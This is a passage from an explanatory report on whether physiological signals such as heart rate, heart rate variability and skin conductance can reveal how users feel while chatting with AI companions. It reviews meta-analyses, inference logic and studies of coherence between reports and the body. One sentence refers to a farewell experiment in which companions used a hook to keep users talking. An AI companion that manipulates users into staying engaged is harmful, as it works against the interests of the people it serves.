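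Skin conductance was again higher for the arousing sets (p < 0.001), with no clear difference between pleasant and unpleasant ones (p = 0.11). Heart rate showed no overall difference between pleasant and unpleasant sets (p = 0.31). It was lower for the arousing unpleasant pictures (mutilation and dead bodies) than for the calmer unpleasant ones (such as pollution and illness). Among the arousing sets, the difference in heart rate between pleasant and unpleasant pictures was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). In contrast, an earlier study by the same researchers, of men standing still, had found an effect of valence on heart rate.

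### Why the heart can slow down or speed up

The experiments above mostly measured people who were sitting or standing still and taking something in. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that their participants' hearts slowed because the arousing material demanded more attention. But heart rate usually rises when people have to act, because the body is preparing for effort. It also rises when people recall emotional memories, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

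Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed research on emotions more widely and found that unpleasant feelings could raise or lower heart rate. According to Brouwer and colleagues, she proposed that the direction depends on how passive the emotion is. Contentment and sadness without crying tend to slow the heart, while joy and anger tend to speed it up. Each pair includes a pleasant and an unpleasant feeling, so if Kreibig is right, heart rate is better evidence of readiness to act than of valence.

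A conversation with a companion includes both passive and active moments. Suppose a user reads a message that reminds them of a quarrel with their sister. Their heart may slow as they read, then speed up as they remember the quarrel and type an angry account of it. They feel bad throughout, but an evaluator who treated a faster heart rate as a sign of pleasant feelings would conclude that their mood had improved.

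Heart rate variability has given equally inconsistent results. Brouwer and colleagues found that RMSSD, adjusted for the average interval between beats, was higher for arousing material and did not depend clearly on pleasantness. Takahashi and colleagues found a higher RMSSD for unpleasant pictures and no effect of arousal. Studies of work stress and fear usually find that variability falls. Breathing may explain some of these differences. Brouwer and colleagues did not correct for it, and a few slow, deep breaths during the arousing material would have raised RMSSD.

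### Looking for the pattern of each emotion

Even if no single signal measures valence, a combination of signals might identify particular emotions. For example, fear might raise both heart rate and conductance, while disgust might raise only conductance. Psychologists sometimes call a pattern unique to one emotion a fingerprint.

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined the results of 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults to look for a fingerprint of each emotion, meaning a distinct pattern of bodily signals. The experimenters had tried to make people feel a particular emotion, for instance by showing them a film, asking them to imagine a scene or provoking them. For each signal, Siegel and colleagues calculated an effect size, the average change from baseline divided by a standard deviation. If participants' heart rates had a standard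 deviation of 10 beats a minute, an effect size of 0.33 would mean an average rise of 3.3 beats a minute.

The table gives the average effects. A dagger marks those whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Heart rate variability | Skin conductance level | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52† | −0.18 | 0.19 | 0.45† |
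| Fear | 0.49† | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.61† |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25† | 0.48† |
| Sadness | 0.36† | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.45† |
| Happiness | 0.33† | 0.19 | 0.35† | 0.50† |
| Neutral task | 0.21 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.15 |

Skin conductance responses increased by similar amounts in all five emotions and showed no clear increase in neutral tasks. They can therefore help to show that something emotional happened, but they hardly distinguish happiness from anger. Heart rate rose about as much in sadness as in happiness; in the example above, the difference would be 0.3 beats a minute. Disgust stands out because it had no effect on heart rate, but neutral tasks did not clearly raise heart rate either, so this would not identify disgust in practice.

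Siegel and colleagues also analysed other signals, including blood pressure and breathing. Their summary says that 59.4% of autonomic variables increased on average, while their detailed results show increases in 22 of 35 combinations of signal and emotion, or about 63%. By either count, emotions usually have some effect on the body. But the average effects of different emotions overlap, and results for the same emotion vary considerably between studies. For heart rate in fear, sampling error could not explain about 83% of the variation in results. Studies of fear in students found almost no change in heart rate, whereas studies of members of the public found a marked rise.

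The true effects may be smaller still, because journals are less likely to publish weak results. When Siegel and colleagues modelled a severe version of this bias, the average effect of happiness across all signals fell from 0.32 to 0.18.

They also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to use several signals together to identify which of five emotions or a neutral state each case came from. It was right for 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. Anger was the most common category, with 75 cases, so a program that always answered "anger" would have scored 31.1%. The classifier correctly identified only 5 of the 39 cases of happiness.

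This test was hard and partly unfair because the classifier had only the average results of each study. More than half of the values were missing and had to be estimated, since few studies record every signal. Siegel and colleagues suggest trying a classifier that learns from one person's recordings, which might do better. Still, their result is evidence against a pattern general enough for a researcher to look up and apply to any user.

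### The case for partly distinct patterns

Kreibig drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. Her review covered 134 studies and 16 emotions, according to Siegel and colleagues. A table in the Penn State textbook summarises her findings for positive emotions. In contentment, sympathetic activity falls and parasympathetic activity rises, while the opposite happens in happiness. Both branches become more active in amusement and joy.

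These patterns are only partly distinct, since amusement and joy share one. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* similarly reports that, in the wider literature, sympathetic activity dominates in fear and anger, which call for action, while parasympathetic activity dominates in relief and contentment, but also in sadness. If that is right, nervous system activity differs more clearly between active and passive states than between good and bad feelings.

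The two reviews differ partly because they combined the evidence differently. Kreibig reported the most typical response for each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. Suppose four studies of ten people each find a rise, with an effect of 0.5, and one study of 200 people finds no effect. The typical result is a rise, but the average effect weighted by number of participants is only 0.08. Siegel and colleagues weighted studies by their precision, which mostly depends on their size, so small studies with striking results had less influence.

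Kreibig also separated disgust at contamination from disgust at injury, because the body seems to respond differently to them, whereas Siegel and colleagues put all disgust together. If one kind speeds up the heart and the other slows it, their average could be close to zero even though both responses are real. The effect of 0.07 for heart rate in disgust is consistent with this. But a researcher who invents a new subtype whenever results conflict can make almost any results look orderly. The fair test is to name the subtypes in advance and see whether new participants show the predicted difference.

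These choices reflect a disagreement about what an emotion is. On what Siegel and colleagues call the classical view, each emotion has its own bodily pattern, and differences between episodes of anger come mostly from measurement error, weak experiments or people's attempts to control their feelings. Some of its defenders argue that laboratory experiments are too mild to produce the full pattern. Siegel and colleagues think the differences are part of the emotion. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each response places different demands on the heart and lungs, so they don't expect a single pattern.

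The meta-analysis supports them on how much the responses vary, but not yet on why. Few of the studies recorded what participants were doing or preparing to do, so Siegel and colleagues could not test whether the differences matched the demands of the situation. The classical view has a problem too, because if differences in method hid the fingerprints, accounting for those differences should have made the results more consistent. But the study features that Siegel and colleagues examined, such as how the experimenters produced the emotion, explained at most about 5% of the variation for any emotion.

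Successful classifiers have not settled the argument. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments, published in 2010 and 2013, that used the same films and music to produce emotions. In each experiment, researchers found a pattern of bodily signals that distinguished the emotions, but the two patterns were different. An evaluator could likewise find a pattern that works for one group of users and fails for the next, so they would need to test any pattern on people whose data were not used to find it.

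In *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a senior author of the 2018 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, writes that four meta-analyses have looked for consistent and specific fingerprints of emotions and none has found them. That is strong evidence against fingerprints in the strict sense, but Barrett is firmer than the evidence allows, because it doesn't rule out weaker tendencies. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that a 2004 analysis by Stemmler found some consistency in anger and fear, along with a lot of variation. A weak tendency might still help to compare the averages of two large groups of users, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether one user was telling the truth about feeling happy.

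### Positive emotions and love

Most of this research concerns unpleasant emotions. Of the 739 effect sizes in the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, 286 were for anger and 99 were for happiness. AI companions are supposed to make people feel amused, comforted or loved, so the evidence on positive emotions matters more for evaluating them.

Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions*, combined results from 6,546 participants on eleven emotions, including joy, gratitude, pride, amusement and two kinds of love. They found either no increase in autonomic activity or weak increases that varied greatly between studies. Adam Mickiewicz University, where the first author works, says that the pattern was similar for all eleven emotions.

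Kreibig took part in this work, although her 2010 review is the best-known recent case for distinct patterns. The researchers describe their conclusions as hypotheses for future studies to test, and many positive emotions have had little study, so the newer analysis doesn't show that she was wrong. But it gives an evaluator little reason to expect joy to look different from gratitude on a sensor, or either to produce a large response.

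The University of Amsterdam's repository lists 180 studies, whereas a library catalogue entry for Behnke and colleagues lists 120 articles and 686 effect sizes. Both records give the same number of participants, and one article can report several studies, so the two counts may well describe the same evidence.

Two of the eleven emotions are especially relevant to companions. People feel attachment love towards someone they turn to for comfort and security, and nurturant love towards someone who needs their care. A companion could inspire both. A lonely user may turn to it for reassurance after a bad day, and some Replika users have felt that their chatbot had needs they ought to meet.

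The evidence on attachment love is inconsistent. *The affective processing of loved familiar faces and names* describes picture studies in which the faces of loved people raised both heart rate and skin conductance. Penn State's summary of Kreibig's review also reports more skin conductance responses for affection, but a slower heart rate. The results may differ because a photograph of one's own partner or parent brings a whole relationship to mind, unlike the sight of a stranger's affectionate family. If so, a companion's messages might have little effect on the body at first and more after months of use, but picture studies can't show whether this happens.

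Nurturant love seems to produce a weaker response. Researchers often try to produce it with pictures of babies or young animals, which people tend to find pleasant but not very arousing. *Emotional State of Being Moved Elicited by Films* reports that films chosen to produce feelings of attachment led to no more skin conductance responses than neutral films, and no difference in heart rate. The researchers compared this result with earlier findings on babies, so what they called attachment probably counts as nurturant love. Participants' smiling muscles were more active during these films and their frowning muscles less active, so the lack of response in the heart and skin doesn't mean that they felt nothing.

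*Feeling good* (2011) tested the two kinds of love separately. Participants looked at sets of images meant to produce attachment love, nurturant love, amusement, awe, eager anticipation or no emotion, and the researchers found a different profile of sympathetic and parasympathetic activity for each emotion. Comparing the same people across all the sets made these differences easier to detect, because it removed the variation between people's bodies. But each emotion had its own images, so the profiles could partly reflect what the images showed. Behnke and colleagues' analysis, published in 2022, still found only weak and variable responses overall. If a user says they love their companion, a flat heart rate and skin conductance give little reason to doubt them.

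## What else moves these signals, and what can be inferred from a change?

Emotions change heart rate and skin conductance, but so do typing, mental arithmetic, a warm room and coffee. This problem is called nonspecificity. Someone chatting with a companion is also reading, thinking, typing and perhaps speaking, often at the same moments when an evaluator is trying to detect an emotion.

### Mental effort

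Some of the clearest measurements of mental effort come from research on driving. In *Impact of Cognitive Workload on Physiological Arousal and Performance*, Son, Mehler and colleagues (2011) had 30 men drive along a simulated highway while listening to a series of digits. At the easiest level, the men repeated each digit aloud. At the middle level they said the digit one before the latest, and at the hardest level the digit two before the latest. The table gives the average rise compared with driving without the digit task.

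| Task | Heart rate (beats a minute) | Skin conductance level (µS) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest digit | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Repeat the digit before it | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| Repeat the digit two before it | +6.5 | +1.1 |

The men spoke at every level, so speech explains little of the difference in heart rate of five beats a minute between the easiest and hardest levels. Winton and colleagues found a similar difference between slides of sexual scenes and injuries, but they measured a brief peak rather than a two-minute average. Skin conductance levelled off, and its last small rise could have been due to chance.

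The hardest task may have upset the men as well as taxing them. While driving, men in their sixties got 37% of its answers wrong, compared with 7% for those aged 25 to 35. If frustration over mistakes had caused the response, the older men should have responded more strongly, but their heart rate rose by 5.2 beats a minute and the younger men's by 7.8. This suggests that effort alone can have a sizeable effect, though it isn't conclusive because older bodies may respond less. Mehler, Reimer and Coughlin (2012) also found that both signals rose with mental demand among 108 drivers from their twenties to their sixties.

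Most chats take less mental effort than remembering digits while driving. But a user searching for words to describe a parent's death is making a mental effort as well as grieving, and a sensor records their combined effect.

### Typing, speaking and breathing

In *Psychophysiological patterns during cell phone text messaging* (2009), twelve students sent and received texts for a minute each, with electrodes on the palm of the hand that wasn't typing. While they were sending, their average heart rate rose from 78.6 to 82.1 beats a minute and their breathing from 13.7 to 18.1 breaths a minute. Their average skin conductance more than doubled, from 4.2 to 9.3 µS, but its standard deviation while sending was 11.0 µS, so a few students with very large rises probably account for much of the increase.

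The students also rated their stress at 4.2 out of 10 while sending, up from 2.8 beforehand, so some of the change may be emotional. Twelve people are too few for precise figures. Even so, an evaluator who compares a companion chat with sitting quietly should expect a rise, and might also have found one if the user had been texting someone about a routine matter.

People speak to voice companions instead of typing, and Quigley and colleagues list speaking among the most notable influences on heart recordings in daily life, along with physical activity, changes of posture and the sleep-wake cycle. The easiest driving task gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, since it involved little more than listening to digits and saying them. Telling a long story aloud could well have a larger effect.

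Speech affects the heart partly through breathing. According to Quigley and colleagues, some laboratory tasks change breathing by only two or three breaths a minute, which has a modest effect on heart rate variability. Speech and deliberate calming breaths can have a much larger effect. If a companion tells an anxious user to breathe slowly, the slow breathing may raise RMSSD whether or not the user feels calmer. A sharp, deep breath also normally causes a skin conductance response, and a sigh or a burst of laughter could do the same.

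The rhythm of a conversation can also affect heart rate data. Quigley and colleagues warn that events repeated at regular intervals can create their own pattern in the heartbeat. Researchers usually attribute variation with a cycle of about 2.5 to 8 seconds to breathing, but a voice companion that took a turn every five seconds might add to that variation.

### Novelty and attention

A new or unexpected event usually produces a skin conductance response and a brief slowing of the heart, even if the event is emotionally neutral. This reaction, called the orienting response, shrinks as the event becomes familiar. A notification sound or a sudden movement by an avatar can trigger it, and a long wait for a reply may make the response to the reply larger.

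Habituation matters most when researchers follow the same people over time. A user's responses may be large in the first session and much smaller by the tenth. The user may only have got used to the companion's voice and writing style, but an evaluator could mistake the drop for fading affection. Strong responses from a first-time user are also poor evidence of enthusiasm, because they may only reflect novelty.

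### Posture, temperature, drugs and time of day

Standing up commonly raises heart rate by ten beats a minute or more, more than most of the emotional effects described so far. Movement also disturbs the sensors. A user who shifts in a chair or reaches for a drink during a chat can therefore produce a change unrelated to the companion.

Other influences work more slowly. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors* (Damoun, Amekran and colleagues, 2024) lists time of day, temperature, noise, diet, alcohol, smoking and other drugs among the things that alter heart rate variability. Few of these change much during a fifteen-minute chat, so they are unlikely to explain a response to one message. But they can distort comparisons between people or between sessions on different days.

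The effects of caffeine are hard to correct for after the data are collected. Quigley and colleagues consider an effect on the heart plausible, but they found too little evidence on how caffeine, alcohol and tobacco act, or for how long, so they advise researchers to have all participants abstain in the same way. Some antidepressants also affect heart rate and its variability. If people with depression are more likely than others to use a companion, a difference in these measures between heavy users and non-users may be due to medication rather than the companion.

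Careful researchers control many conditions that could affect these signals. For *Assessing the clinical reliability of short-term heart rate variability*, participants avoided intense exercise for 48 hours and alcohol for 12, and had no caffeine or nicotine after waking. The researchers also kept the place, time and room temperature as steady as they could. But *Exploring EEG and ECG in Music Listening*, which covers research on how music affects emotion, reports that twelve of eighteen studies did not mention room conditions. Only one followed the advice to report the time of day and keep it the same for everyone.

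### Reasoning backwards from the signal

Most experiments in this field start with a psychological state and measure the body. For example, a researcher shows people frightening films and finds that their skin conductance rises. An evaluator wants to do the reverse and infer what the user felt from a rise in conductance. John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary explained why that inference is risky in *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (1990). Even if emotion raises the signal, a rise does not prove that there was emotion, just as a wet street does not prove that it rained, since someone may have washed a car.

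Cacioppo and Tassinary classified the links between psychological states and bodily signals by whether one state or many produce the signal, and by whether the link holds everywhere or only in certain situations. They call a signal a marker if only one state produces it within a given situation. A researcher can infer that state from the marker as long as the situation stays the same. They call a signal an outcome if many states produce it and the link depends on the situation. Heart rate and EDA during an ordinary chat are outcomes in this sense.

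The evidence can still shift the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

P(state | signal) is the probability that the user was in a state, given that the signal appeared. P(signal | state) is the probability of the signal in that state, which laboratory experiments estimate. P(state) is how common the state is, whether or not the signal appears.

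Suppose that each minute of a chat is spent in distress, delight, effort or calm, and that a "burst" means several skin conductance responses within a minute. The second and third columns of this table show invented figures for each state's share of all minutes and the chance of a burst in that state.

| State | Share of all minutes | Chance of a burst in such a minute | Share of all minutes with this state and a burst | Probability of the state, given a burst |
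|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 5% | 60% | 3% | 12% |
| Delight | 10% | 60% | 6% | 24% |
| Effort | 25% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Calm | 60% | 10% | 6% | 24% |

The fourth column adds up to 25%, the share of all minutes that contain a burst. Dividing each entry in that column by 25% gives the last column. Bursts are more likely during distress or delight than during effort, but effort is still the most likely explanation for a burst, because the user spends more time thinking than feeling anything strongly.

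The burst raises the probability of an emotional minute, whether distress or delight, from 15% to 36%, and lowers the probability of calm from 60% to 24%. If a user claimed to have been calm throughout, a run of bursts would be a reason to ask more. But delight was twice as likely as distress before the burst and is still twice as likely after it. The burst therefore gives no evidence of valence and can't help an evaluator who doubts that a user enjoyed the conversation.

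That result depends on bursts being equally likely in distress and delight. This is a simplification, though Siegel and colleagues found similar average skin responses in happiness, anger and fear. A small difference would have little effect. If bursts occurred in 66% of distressed minutes, the odds of delight over distress would fall from 2 to 1.8.

The answer is more sensitive to how common each state is. Suppose a user in crisis spends 30% of their time in distress, 5% in delight, 25% in effort and 40% in calm. With the original chances of a burst in each state, the probability that a burst reflects distress is now 51%. Most of what the evaluator learns about valence here comes from knowing that the user is in crisis, and evaluators seldom have good figures for how users divide their time between states.

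The absence of a burst is weak evidence too. In the invented example, 40% of delighted minutes pass without one.

### The same heartbeat with different feelings

Researchers can screen out some other causes of a change and then ask people what they feel. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) did this in daily life with 52 participants, who wore heart and motion sensors eight hours a day for about fourteen days. A phone app prompted them for a report whenever the interval between heartbeats changed by more than roughly 167 ms over eight seconds, a threshold that was adjusted for each person. For someone whose heart beats 75 times a minute, that would mean speeding up to about 95 or slowing to about 62. The app sent no prompt if the person had moved substantially or changed posture in the previous 30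 seconds.

At each prompt, participants rated their valence and arousal on 100-point scales and described their feelings in their own words. For the 46 people with enough usable data, the researchers sorted each person's episodes into groups with similar changes in six measures of the heart and circulation, and found three to eight groups per person.

Episodes within a group often felt different, which suggests that bodily patterns don't reveal feelings. Within a group, valence ratings covered a range of about 46 points on average, and arousal ratings about 47. One participant used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for many episodes in all four of their groups.

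Removing movement therefore didn't leave a clean signal of emotion. The motion sensors couldn't rule out effort, speech or a recent coffee, and the researchers left EDA out of this analysis. More detailed measurements might also separate episodes that these six grouped together. But the prompts came when heart activity changed by a large amount, which is when an evaluator would be most tempted to infer a feeling from the recording.

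### When the signal falls

Companions are often meant to comfort, and comfort can slow the heart, but so can sitting still after walking to the laboratory, losing interest, paying close attention to a message, or finishing a task. In the texting study, average heart rate fell from 82.1 beats a minute while participants were sending texts to 77.4 in the rest period that followed. A user's heart rate could drop similarly when they put the phone down after a chat, however the conversation went.

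These influences can also cancel out. If comfort lowered a user's heart rate by three beats a minute while typing raised it by three, the recording would show no change, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the companion had no effect.

Recovery from earlier stress is the most troublesome alternative explanation for a fall in heart rate. People often turn to a companion when they are upset, and their heart rate would eventually fall anyway. To credit the companion, a researcher would need to show that people recover faster with it than without it.

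Psychologists have tested a general version of this idea, called the undoing hypothesis, which holds that positive emotions speed the body's recovery from negative ones. *The Influence of Positive Emotions on Cardiovascular Recovery in Esports* (Chwiłkowska, 2025) describes the first experiment, published by Fredrickson and Levenson in 1998. Sixty people watched a film of a man edging along the ledge of a skyscraper, then one of four clips. Those who saw waves or a puppy returned to their resting state faster than those who saw a neutral or sad clip. *The Undoing Effect of Positive Emotions* (2000) reports the same pattern in 170 people whom the researchers had first made anxious.

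Later evidence has given the hypothesis less support. *The undoing effect of positive emotions* (Behnke, Pietruch and colleagues, 2023) combined 72 effect sizes from 16 studies with 1,220 participants. In most cases, positive emotion did not speed recovery compared with a neutral condition. The paper did find an effect when researchers had combined several measures of the heart and circulation into a single index.

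A combined index may be more sensitive, because errors in the separate measures partly cancel out. But the two early experiments that supported the hypothesis also used a combined index, so the exception may be partly due to those experiments. The definition of recovery also matters. Chwiłkowska cites a 2018 review in which seven studies timed how long the body took to return to its resting range and stay there, and six of them supported the hypothesis. Only two of the 17 studies that used other definitions fully supported it.

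Her own experiment measured recovery time after a ten-minute match of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. Players then watched either amusing or neutral clips, and the two groups took about equally long to recover (effect size −0.14, confidence interval −0.44 to 0.19). This result is consistent with a modest effect but doesn't support a large one.

A conversation with a companion that responds to the user's own troubles might have more effect than a film clip of a puppy. For now, though, how quickly a user's heart rate falls is not good evidence of whether they found comfort, and a heart rate that stays high is not a good reason to doubt a user who says they did.

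### What a controlled comparison can remove

A good experiment can control for most of these rival causes. If the same people talk to a companion and to a plain chatbot at the same time of day, in the same room and chair, then temperature, medication and the effort of typing affect both recordings, and subtracting one recording from the other removes much of their influence. Varying the order of the two chats keeps novelty and tiredness from favouring either. If separate groups use the two systems instead, random assignment can balance these causes between the groups, provided there are enough people.

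This is a strong reply, and it's why laboratory studies can show that arousing pictures raise skin conductance. In Cacioppo and Tassinary's terms, the experimenter tries to create a situation where the signal has fewer possible causes. In the invented example, suppose a researcher could exclude every minute of effort. A burst would then have a 40% chance of meaning delight, a 40% chance of meaning calm and a 20% chance of meaning distress. Emotion is now the most likely explanation, at 60% in total, but delight is still twice as likely as distress.

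The comparison also doesn't rule out causes that the companion itself changes. An engaging companion may surprise users more, ask harder questions, make them laugh or draw longer answers. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, for example, sensors would have picked up both users' curiosity and the extra typing that followed the hook. Making everyone type the same amount would solve that problem, but it would also remove part of the difference between companions.

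The result also depends on the control condition. Chwiłkowska notes that only two of the recovery studies in the 2023 meta-analysis checked whether their neutral condition was neutral, and one of those found it slightly unpleasant. If a plain chatbot used as the control annoys people, a companion may seem soothing only because it annoys them less.

Finally, an experiment of this kind estimates an average difference. It might show that a companion raises skin conductance by an average of 0.3 µS across a hundred users. An evaluator still couldn't infer from this whether a particular response in one user came from the companion's message, the effort of answering it or a knock at the door.

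## How closely do bodily signals agree with what people say they feel?

Coherence is the degree to which reported feelings and bodily signals rise and fall together. If coherence were high, a reading that contradicted a user's answer would be a good reason to doubt the answer, but if it is low, even honest answers will often contradict the readings.

### Agreement between people and within one person

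Researchers can compare different people and ask whether those who report more arousal also have higher skin conductance. Or they can follow one person and ask whether their conductance is higher when they report more arousal. The two methods can give opposite results, as in this invented example of three users who rate their arousal from 1 to 9 after each of three messages.

| User | Arousal ratings | Skin conductance level (µS) |
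|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3, 4 | 12.0, 12.5, 13.0 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7 | 8.0, 8.5, 9.0 |
| Carla | 7, 8, 9 | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 |

Within each user, ratings and conductance rise together, with a correlation of 1. But the correlation between the three users' average ratings and average conductance is −.99, because Carla reports the most arousal and has the lowest conductance. Ana may simply have more active sweat glands.

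Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, recommend the within-person method, partly because it removes such differences between bodies. They add that comparing people's averages hides changes over time, and that people may find it hard to rate their feelings relative to other people's. Studies that compared people with one another have typically found little or no agreement between reported feelings and bodily signals.

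Evaluating a companion requires within-person agreement. To check whether a user enjoyed a particular message, the evaluator has to know how that user's signals differ between moments they enjoy and moments they don't. A single questionnaire after the chat isn't enough to learn this, because it gives only one rating per person. Ratings before and after the chat aren't enough either, because with only two points, any two measurements that both change will have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

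In film studies, people can give many ratings of their feelings by turning a dial as they watch. Using the dial seems to have little effect on their responses. In a 2005 experiment, Mauss and colleagues found little or no difference between the bodily and facial responses of people who used a dial and people who didn't. Users can't turn a dial while typing, but they can rate their feelings afterward as they watch a recording of the conversation, though these ratings depend on memory.

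### Turning two recordings into one number

Skin conductance lags behind the event that changes it, so researchers often shift one recording against the other before comparing them. If they try every shift from ten seconds early to ten seconds late, in one-second steps, they get 21 correlations for each person and usually keep the largest.

The average correlation across participants depends on whether researchers keep the sign of each person's correlation. If half of the participants had a correlation of .6 and the other half −.6, the average would be zero with the signs and .6 without them. In a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, whose results Mauss and colleagues list, 56 Japanese adults continuously rated their arousal during five films. The average correlation between these ratings and skin conductance level ranged from −.08 to .20 with the signs kept, and from .44 to .62 without them.

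The high correlations in the second set of figures are weak evidence of agreement, because the neutral film scored .60 and the amusing one only .44. If the method were picking up emotion, the neutral film should have scored lowest. Keeping the largest of 21 correlations pushes every result away from zero, and two recordings that drift slowly will often correlate over a few minutes by coincidence. Mauss and colleagues describe a stricter test, which is to pair one person's ratings with another person's bodily recording and see whether ratings and recordings from the same person agree more closely.

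### Films, speeches and conversations

The table shows average within-person correlations from three studies in Mauss and colleagues' review, all of which included only women. The correlations keep their signs, so a negative correlation for the time between heartbeats means that the heart beat faster as the rating rose.

| Situation | What participants rated | Skin conductance level | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
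| Film, 59 students (2005) | Amusement | .51 | .22 (combined index) |
| The same film | Sadness | −.39 | .00 (combined index) |
| Film, 160 adults (2023) | Pleasantness | .41 | −.06 (time between beats) |
| Stressful speech, the same adults | Pleasantness | −.01 | −.12 (time between beats) |
| Talk with a stranger, 186 students (2014) | Strength of feeling | .07 | −.08 (time between beats) |

The 2005 film had an amusing scene, a sad scene and another amusing scene, and the 2023 film had the same sequence. During the 2005 film, skin conductance rose with amusement and fell with sadness, probably because the amusing scenes were livelier, so it followed pleasantness fairly well. In a film that moved between contentment and terror, conductance could well rise as pleasantness fell.

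Agreement also varied widely between people. During the 2023 film, individual correlations between pleasantness and conductance ranged from −.82 to .95. An evaluator who applied the average of .41 to every user would mistake less pleasant feelings for more pleasant ones in some users.

Heart rate agreed less well with reports. In *Accessible Neurobehavioral Anger-Related Markers for Vulnerability to Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms*, male soldiers watched a film that made them angry, then rated their anger while watching it again. Average heart rate was clearly higher in the angriest part than in the calmest part, but the average correlation between a man's ratings and his own heart rate was only .12. An effect that is easy to detect in a group can therefore be a poor guide to what one person feels from moment to moment.

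Even the higher correlations are of limited help in predicting a rating. Take a user whose ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. An evaluator who always guessed this user's average would typically be wrong by about 20 points. With a correlation of r between ratings and signal, the typical error shrinks to:

20 × √(1 − r²)

The error is about 17 points for a correlation of .51 and still almost exactly 20 for .07, the correlation from the talk with a stranger.

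The students had watched an upsetting film and then discussed it with a stranger. That conversation resembles a companion chat more closely than watching a film does. The researchers scored how far each rating was from neutral in either direction. That score should suit skin conductance, but the correlation between the two was still close to zero. One reason may be that the average includes students the researchers had told to hide their feelings or to think about the film differently. Hiding feelings weakened the agreement between ratings and heartbeat.

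Problems with sensors don't fully explain the weak result. In the 2005 film study, participants' ratings of their feelings correlated at about .73 with how amused or sad they looked to trained observers. In the talk with a stranger, the equivalent correlations were only .12 for positive expressions and −.13 for negative ones. People in conversation manage their faces, choose their words and react to several things at once, so correlations from film studies are a poor guide to what sensors will show during a chat.

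### Coherence in daily life and its link to wellbeing

Some theorists expect coherence between feelings and bodily responses to be good for people because it helps them deal with whatever caused the feelings. Brown and colleagues tested this in *Coherence between subjective experience and physiology in emotion* (2020). Their 63 participants rated how negative or positive they felt during four film clips, and the researchers combined heart, skin and blood pressure measurements into one index. The absolute correlation between the ratings and the index averaged .37 and ranged from .17 to .60 across participants. People with a coherence score one standard deviation higher had wellbeing scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

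These people had also taken part in a 2010 study comparing meditators, dancers and people with neither kind of training. In that study, meditators had the highest coherence and the untrained group the lowest. Practice in noticing the body may therefore raise coherence, though people who already notice their bodies may also be more likely to take up meditation. The link with wellbeing could partly reflect differences between the three groups.

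Later studies have not clearly confirmed the link. Among the 160 women in the 2023 study, agreement between ratings and bodily signals did not predict wellbeing six months later. *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life* (Van Doren et al., 2021) combined repeated questions about feelings with portable sensors over four weeks. On average, participants' feelings and bodily signals rose and fell together, which shows that coherence isn't confined to the laboratory. But coherence varied substantially between people, and the researchers found no credible link with wellbeing.

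### Reports and three signals in one analysis

A combination of signals might reveal agreement that a single signal would miss. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, tested this by showing 51 people 56 pictures for six seconds each. They recorded heart rate, SCRs from the foot and pupil size, and participants rated their valence and arousal after every picture.

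Each signal on its own was modestly related to the ratings. Heart rate slowed more for pictures that people found unpleasant. SCRs were larger when people reported more arousal and when they reported more unpleasant feelings, but neither rating predicted SCRs once the analysis included both. Since people tended to find the unpleasant pictures more arousing, the researchers could not tell whether SCRs were related to arousal or to unpleasantness. Some participants showed the reverse of the group's pattern.

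The researchers then looked for dimensions along which many measurements vary together, and found two. The first captured about 29% of the variation and reflected ratings and all three bodily signals moving together. The second captured about 25%, and over 99% of the contribution to it came from the bodily signals, which varied together in a way that had almost nothing to do with reported valence or arousal.

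Cuve and colleagues point out that the second dimension resembles the orienting response. Whatever its cause, it means that an evaluator can't count heart rate and SCRs as two independent measurements when both seem to contradict a user's report of feeling calm. Both signals may reflect the same reaction, which the user was never asked about.

### How measurement error lowers a correlation

Some of the weak agreement comes from imperfect measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than random error. If a rating has a reliability of 0.7, 30% of its variation comes from random error, such as careless movements of the rating dial.

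Random errors in the rating have no connection with random errors in the sensor, so they don't make the two measurements rise and fall together any more or less. But they do make each measurement vary more, and a correlation compares the shared variation with the total. The result is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of signal)

If the true correlation between feelings and bodily signals is .5, and the measures of each have reliabilities of .7 and .6, the observed correlation would be .5 × √(.7 × .6), or about .32. With the same measures, even a perfect correlation would be observed as only about .65.

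A researcher can also estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. With these invented reliabilities, the soldiers' .12 would become .19, and the .07 from the talk with a stranger would become .11. Error of this size would not explain the low agreement in those studies. Much lower reliabilities could, but a sensor that unreliable would be useless for checking people's answers.

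The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a user laughs and accidentally knocks an electrode and turns the dial at the same moment, those errors create agreement between the measures. Researchers also need to know how reliably each measure tracks changes within one person, which may be much less reliable than its measurement of differences between people. The high reliability figures for PANAS, for example, come from comparing people.

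A narrow range of feelings also lowers correlations. Mauss and colleagues advise researchers to use material that produces strong and varied emotion, because coherence is hard to measure in a person whose feelings hardly change. Many chats with a companion are pleasant and uneventful, so low coherence in them could be due to the chat rather than the user or the sensor.

### When the report and the body disagree

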